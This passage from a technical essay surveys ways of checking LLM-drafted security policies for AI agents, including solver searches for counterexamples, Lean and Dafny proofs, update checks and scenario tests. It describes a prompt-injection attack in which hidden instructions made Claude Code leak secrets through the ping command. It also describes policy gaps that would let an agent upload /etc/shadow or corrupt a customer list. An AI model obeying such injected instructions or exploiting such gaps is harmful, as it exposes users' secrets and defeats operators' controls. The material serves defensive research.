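| APPA's unknown labels | A guessed label for an unannotated tool's results | The casts and their ceilings, the contracts of annotated tools, and whatever unannotated tools do with their arguments |
| SAMOS | The agent's choice of which tools to combine | The tools' behaviour, their labels, and the routing of every call through the gateway |
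| Doshi and colleagues' proposal | The agent's willingness to follow written instructions | The list of harms, the rules drawn from it, the tools' labels, and a policy engine that nobody had built |
| Confinement | A tool's claims about local files and network addresses | The operating system and container, the permitted list, and every permitted remote service |

On a single machine, an operator can confine a shell to a container, which limits what the shell can reach, and use Tether to track secrets within those limits. Neither the container nor Tether can show what a remote service does with the data it receives. A cautious operator can list the company behind the service as a recipient, so that the reader rule blocks confidential queries to it. This would also block legitimate queries if the user's employer had a contract with the service but hadn't recorded the company as a permitted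 reader.

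## Checking a policy against what people meant

Running Tether inside a container gives an operator good control over an agent's commands, but both enforce only the policy they are given. Language models increasingly write the first draft of that policy. One drafted the policy for Tether's tests, and Randori's planning model writes new endorsements for every task. A model's draft can compile and look sensible but forbid nothing.

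### How often drafted access rules go wrong

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, measured such errors for ordinary access rules, such as who may read a patient's prescriptions. They had a model translate each of 372 English statements from the ACRE dataset into Rego, the language of a widely used policy engine. The baseline was a single prompt to Anthropic's Claude, but they don't say which version.

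Their structured method uses the same model in several steps. It splits a statement into parts, such as who may do what to which resource and under what conditions. It then checks the parts against a list of known terms, writes the rule, and returns any errors to the model for up to three rounds of repair.

A rule counted as correct if it compiled, passed a style checker, allowed a test request it should allow and refused one it should refuse. The single prompt produced a correct rule for 15.3% of the statements and the structured method for 50.3%. Most of the difference arose because the single prompt gave no usable rule for 295 of the 372 statements. On the 77 statements for which both methods produced a rule, the single prompt was correct 74.0% of the time and the structured method 90.9%.

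An operator will notice a missing rule. Some of the errors in those 77 rules would be much harder to spot:

| What the statement requires | Statements | Right with the single prompt | Right with the structured method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ban on some action | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| A condition about ownership, such as "their own records" | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| A condition about status, such as "pending" | 9 | 5 | 9 |

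The single prompt got five of the eight bans wrong (62.5%) and left out three of the five ownership conditions (60%), so both percentages come from very small samples. The paper says at one point that the structured method reduced such failures to zero, but the method still got one ban wrong.

The faulty bans typically set a default of refusing any request that no rule allowed, but had no rule explicitly forbidding the action. Suppose the statement is "nurses may not change prescriptions". The default stops nurses from doing so until somebody adds a rule that lets all clinical staff edit medical records. A nurse can then change a prescription, because the default applies only when no rule allows the request.

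Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy acknowledge that passing their tests doesn't show that a rule matches what the statement's author meant. The tests come from the same breakdown of the statement as the rule. If the model misreads "the assigned nurse" as "any nurse", the rule will admit every nurse and may well still pass the tests. The program also adjusts the tests to fit the rule. When a request that should succeed lacks something the rule requires, the program adds it, so a rule with an unwanted extra condition can still pass.

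### Searching for a case that breaks an invariant

A stronger check starts from an invariant, a separate statement of something that must always hold, and looks for a case in which the policy breaks it. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does this before an agent goes into use. A language model drafts rules from information about the tools, examples of ordinary tasks and past attacks. The rules apply to a record of each tool call rather than to the call itself. The record has fixed fields, such as whether the call sends data out and whether an argument came from the user or from untrusted content.

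Each field has a limited list of values, so an automated logic solver called Z3 can consider every possible record. For each invariant, it searches for a record r and a decision v such that

r is a valid record, the policy gives v for r, and v breaks the invariant.

Any such record is a counterexample, and the model must revise the rules. ActGov deploys a policy only if the solver proves that no counterexample exists for any invariant.

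However, the proof covers records, and a language model fills in some of their fields while the agent runs. If an attacker's email causes the model to record the attacker's address as the user's choice, the rules will correctly evaluate a record that is false. Zhang and colleagues make the model choose from a fixed list of values, which limits its errors but doesn't eliminate them.

A policy that blocks every action satisfies any invariant that only forbids actions. Zhang and colleagues built a policy for AgentDojo and tested it on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks. No attack succeeded, but when there was no attacker the agent completed only 10% of the tasks, compared with 60% under a policy built for AgentDyn and 76.7% with no defence. To catch a policy that is too strict, a developer also has to specify some actions the policy must allow.

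Tether's check covers sequences of actions. In the system that Sistla and colleagues built, a developer describes a forbidden state and the states from which a run may start. The claim to prove is that no sequence of allowed actions ā, however long, leads from a starting state S₀ to a forbidden one:

for all ā, not bad(result of running ā from S₀ under the policy).

A language model tries either to prove this claim in Lean or to find a sequence that reaches the forbidden state. Lean checks the result and rejects any invalid proof. The search may also time out without an answer.

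One invariant for Tether's benchmark policy says that secret data never enters the agent's conversation. The policy has four confidentiality levels: public, internal, sensitive and secret. Only reading a local resource or receiving network data can raise the conversation's level T, and the policy blocks both when the data's level ℓ is secret. If the conversation starts at sensitive or below, each step preserves the limit:

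T ⊑ sensitive and ℓ ⊑ sensitive ⟹ T ⊔ ℓ ⊑ sensitive.

By induction, the limit holds after any number of steps.

Sistla and colleagues proved seven invariants of this kind for the benchmark policy, which has 24 rules and many lists of exceptions. They rechecked the invariants each time the model revised the policy to block fewer legitimate actions. Rechecking is useful here because a revision meant to remove a false alarm could easily let an attack through.

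The seven proofs hold for every possible choice of starting labels, so a mislabelled file can never make a proof fail. The published default labels mark /etc/shadow, the file where Linux keeps scrambled passwords, as internal. The upload rules let internal data go to any declared, unblocked host, and every host is declared by default. An agent with administrator rights could apparently upload the file to any unblocked host without breaking any of the seven invariants, because the one about leaks covers only sensitive and secret data. An operator can prevent this by giving the file a stricter label or declaring fewer hosts.

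### Verifying the agent's plan

Soteria (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) also verifies what the agent plans to do. Before calling any tool, the agent writes a branching plan, and the program verifier Dafny checks that every path through it obeys the policy and the tool contracts. These contracts are tool specifications that state what must be true before a call and what will be true after it.

For example, an airline's agent may cancel a reservation only after checking that the passenger hasn't already flown any part of it. The formal rule is that for every cancellation c there is an earlier check c′ with

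c′.reservation = c.reservation and c′.result = true.

The first condition stops the agent from checking one reservation and cancelling another, a kind of mismatch that CaMeLoT's rule about isolating computers did not prevent. If a plan cancels every booking less than 24 hours old without making this check, Dafny rejects it and the model gets a message about what to repair.

In one test on airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed within eight retries. The agent may still depart from its plan, so a monitor also checks each call during the run. He and colleagues tested four models across 207 tasks and found no rule violations with this method, while every other method they compared allowed some.

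This result depends on the rules being right. A language model drafted them from each company's policy documents, and people then checked them clause by clause, spending a few hours on each set of documents. This careful review evidently wasn't enough, because He and colleagues report that they still had to correct some rules and add missing ones while auditing the results.

The proofs depend equally on the tool contracts. Suppose the contract for the tool that checks for past flights requires it to check every flight in a booking, but the tool checks only the first. Dafny would then accept a plan that cancels a partly used ticket. Soteria compares each tool's result with its contract and stops if they conflict, but this check would miss a plausible wrong answer or a hidden copy sent to another company.

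### Checking whether an update widens permissions

Policies change, and reviewers can't reread everything after each edit. According to Zhang and colleagues, a permission system called Progent uses a solver to determine whether an update narrows or widens the set of allowed tool calls. Such a check can be written as a search for a call c that satisfies

new policy allows c and old policy forbids c.

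If no such call exists, the update allows nothing new. If one exists, a reviewer can decide whether it is acceptable. For instance, adding a supplier to a list of approved payees would widen the policy, and the solver could return a payment to that supplier as the example.

This helps direct a reviewer's attention, but it uses the old policy as the standard. If the old policy already let the agent email confidential files to a contractor, an update that keeps that permission will pass. A narrower policy can also break a rule that requires an action. If an update forbids the call that closes an incident ticket, the agent can no longer meet a requirement to close every ticket it opens.

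### An email rule that trusts a mailing list

Suppose a company wants its agent to obey the sentence "no internal document goes outside the company". A model drafts this rule for sending an internal document d to a set of addresses T:

allow(d, T) if every address in T belongs to the company's domain.

An administrator could easily approve this at a glance. To check it, she writes an invariant about people instead of addresses. Let reach(T) be everyone who receives a message sent to T:

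allow(d, T) ⟹ reach(T) ⊆ employees.

The solver finds a counterexample:

d = price list, T = {launch-team}, reach(T) = {Ana, Cy}.

The address launch-team belongs to the company's domain, but it is a mailing list that includes Cy, an outside contractor. If the administrator had written the invariant about addresses, the invariant would have repeated the rule, and the solver would have found nothing wrong.

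She repairs the rule by having it look up each list's members in the company directory:

allow(d, T) if members(T) ⊆ employees.

As with the pricing team's mailing list, the record may omit a real member, so the solver finds another counterexample, in which members(T) = {Ana} but reach(T) = {Ana, Cy}. The administrator adds the assumption that the directory omits nobody, reach(T) ⊆ members(T), and the proof works:

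reach(T) ⊆ members(T) ⊆ employees.

The proof still depends on the company keeping its directory accurate, but that assumption is now written down, and the company can make someone responsible for the directory. The administrator could instead forbid sending internal documents to any mailing list. Users would then have to name every recipient, and she would still have to assume that no employee's mailbox forwards messages elsewhere.

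She also needs to rule out a policy that blocks all email, which she can do by requiring that allow(price list, {Bo}) be true, where Bo is an employee. The invariant covers only email. The agent might put the price list in a calendar invitation, or copy it into a file labelled public and send that. To exclude these routes, she would need rules for every tool that can send data and an invariant about sequences of actions, like Tether's.

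### Agreement with the original words

The example checks one sentence. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, Nvidia, several universities and other organisations, proposes a criterion for a whole policy, which it calls mutual entailment. A formal policy P and its natural-language source N should give the same answer about every action a in every state s that the system can reach:

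P allows a in s ⟺ N allows a in s.

One direction of this condition excludes policies that are too permissive, and the other excludes those that are too strict. If the condition held and N matched what the company really required, there would be no gap of the kind that Choi and colleagues define.

No program can check this condition directly, because N is ambiguous. For example, "no internal document goes outside the company" leaves unclear whether a summary of an internal document counts as one, whether the company's law firm is outside the company, and whether sending a link to a document counts as sending the document. With two plausible answers to each question, the sentence has 2³ = 8 readings, and a formal policy can agree with only one of them. The paper concludes that any automatic judge of agreement will be probabilistic, and it identifies three open problems.

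The first is grounding, which means defining the source's words in terms a policy can use. Even "send" needs a definition. The paper describes an attack on Anthropic's Claude Code in which hidden instructions made the agent leak passwords or keys through ping, a command for testing connections. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data, but not before running ping. The attacker had put the secret in the address given to ping, which sent out that address in a lookup request.

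The paper's other two problems are checkability and synthesis. For checkability, restricting how people write N and P might make comparing them more reliable, but nobody knows whether it would be reliable enough. Synthesis calls for translation programs with a known limit on how far the policy may differ from its source. Current systems mostly rely on a language model whose translation nobody has validated.

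A solver can at least expose ambiguity. If an operator has two models translate the same sentence, the solver can look for an email that one translation allows and the other blocks, such as a price list sent to the law firm. Most people would find it easier to answer a question about that email than to review a formula. The method fails if both models misread the sentence in the same way, because their translations then agree.

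### Summaries, mutation tests and scenarios

A readable summary can help people notice such cases, but it should be generated from the formal policy. If a model summarises the original request instead, the summary will probably repeat what the user asked for, even where the policy differs. A useful summary also states the policy's consequences. For the first version of the email rule, it might read, "The agent may send internal documents to 14 mailing lists, 3 of which have outside members."

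Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy chose Rego partly because they consider it readable for people without technical training. Their program also annotates each rule with the parts of the statement it came from, so that a reviewer can compare the two. They didn't test whether reviewers catch more errors this way.

A mutation test checks the checks themselves, in the same way as damaging a tool specification on purpose. The tester makes one harmful change to a policy that has passed, such as deleting a ban, and sees whether any check now fails. The result over many changes is

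mutation score = harmful changes caught / harmful changes made.

A tester can rerun proofs without running an agent, so it is practical to try every rule.

Tether's benchmark policy seems to have at least one rule that its invariants don't cover. The rule stops an agent that has read untrusted data from overwriting trusted files that hold sensitive data. The seven invariants protect files in certain system locations, but none refers to sensitive files elsewhere. Deleting the rule would probably leave all seven proofs valid, and an attacker could then make the agent corrupt a file such as a customer list.

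Scenarios are concrete cases with expected answers, ideally written by someone who hasn't seen the policy. For the email rule, they might look like this:

| Ana sends the price list to | Company's answer | First rule | Repaired rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bo, an employee | Allow | Allows | Allows |
| launch-team, whose members include Cy | Block | Allows | Blocks |
| The law firm that is reviewing it | Allow | Blocks | Blocks |
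| Bo, whose mailbox forwards to a private account | Block | Allows | Allows |

The law firm case shows a mistake in the original sentence, which the company never meant to apply to its lawyers. Comparing the policy with that sentence could not have exposed the mistake. The forwarding mailbox case shows an assumption that the solver accepted because its input did not describe forwarding.

Scenarios cover only the cases someone thought to include, so they work best alongside an invariant that covers every case in the model. Policies that block nearly all attacks in testing can also differ widely in how many ordinary tasks the agent completes. When Zhang and colleagues had three models draft policies for AgentDyn without human review, attacks succeeded in at most 0.7% of cases with each. But the agent completed between 28.3% and 53.3% of unattacked tasks, depending on which model had drafted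 the policy.

### Whether the last statement can be trusted

A sceptic could object that these checks compare a policy only with what people wrote down, not with what they meant. A solver compares the policy with an invariant, and a scenario test compares it with an expected answer. Another check could test the invariant, but only against another written statement, and people have to trust the last statement without checking it.

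The objection is correct, and no proof can remove the need for that trust. Defenders of these methods can reply that the last statement is easier to get right, because an invariant is usually shorter than the policy it checks. Sistla and colleagues describe each of their seven invariants in a sentence, while the 24 rules take up several pages.

But this comparison makes the invariants look simpler than they are, because several of them use the same lists as the rules, including the lists of local hosts and exempt files. If somebody adds an attacker's server to the list of local hosts, both the rule and the invariant will permit secret data to go there, so a reviewer has to check the lists too. Soteria's policies aren't especially short either, with 24 to 41 formulas for each set of tasks.

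Another reply is that two statements written independently will rarely contain the same mistake. Suppose each has probability p of being wrong about a given case, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The chance that both are wrong is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If p is 10% and the errors are independent, both statements are wrong in 1% of cases. With a correlation of 0.5, the figure rises to 5.5%, so the second statement adds much less protection.

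There is very little evidence about how large this correlation is for agent policies. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy recognise that errors may be correlated when one model writes both the policy and its tests. They plan to separate the two tasks by using different models or involving people, but haven't measured how much this would help.

Their results weakly suggest that an independent check is valuable. Their program searches the original English for phrases such as "their own records" and rejects a rule that lacks the matching condition. The search doesn't use the language model, so it doesn't repeat the model's mistakes. The structured method left out none of the five ownership and nine status conditions, while the single prompt left out seven. But the sample is tiny, and the two methods differ in other ways that may also have helped.

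The corrections He and colleagues made during their audit are a reason for caution. People had reviewed the rules against the source documents, but they started from a model's draft and may have overlooked some of what the model overlooked. A reviewer would probably be more independent if she wrote the invariants and scenarios before seeing the draft, starting from the harms she wanted to prevent. Even then, if nobody at the company thinks of mailboxes that forward messages, the policy, invariants and scenarios will all omit them.
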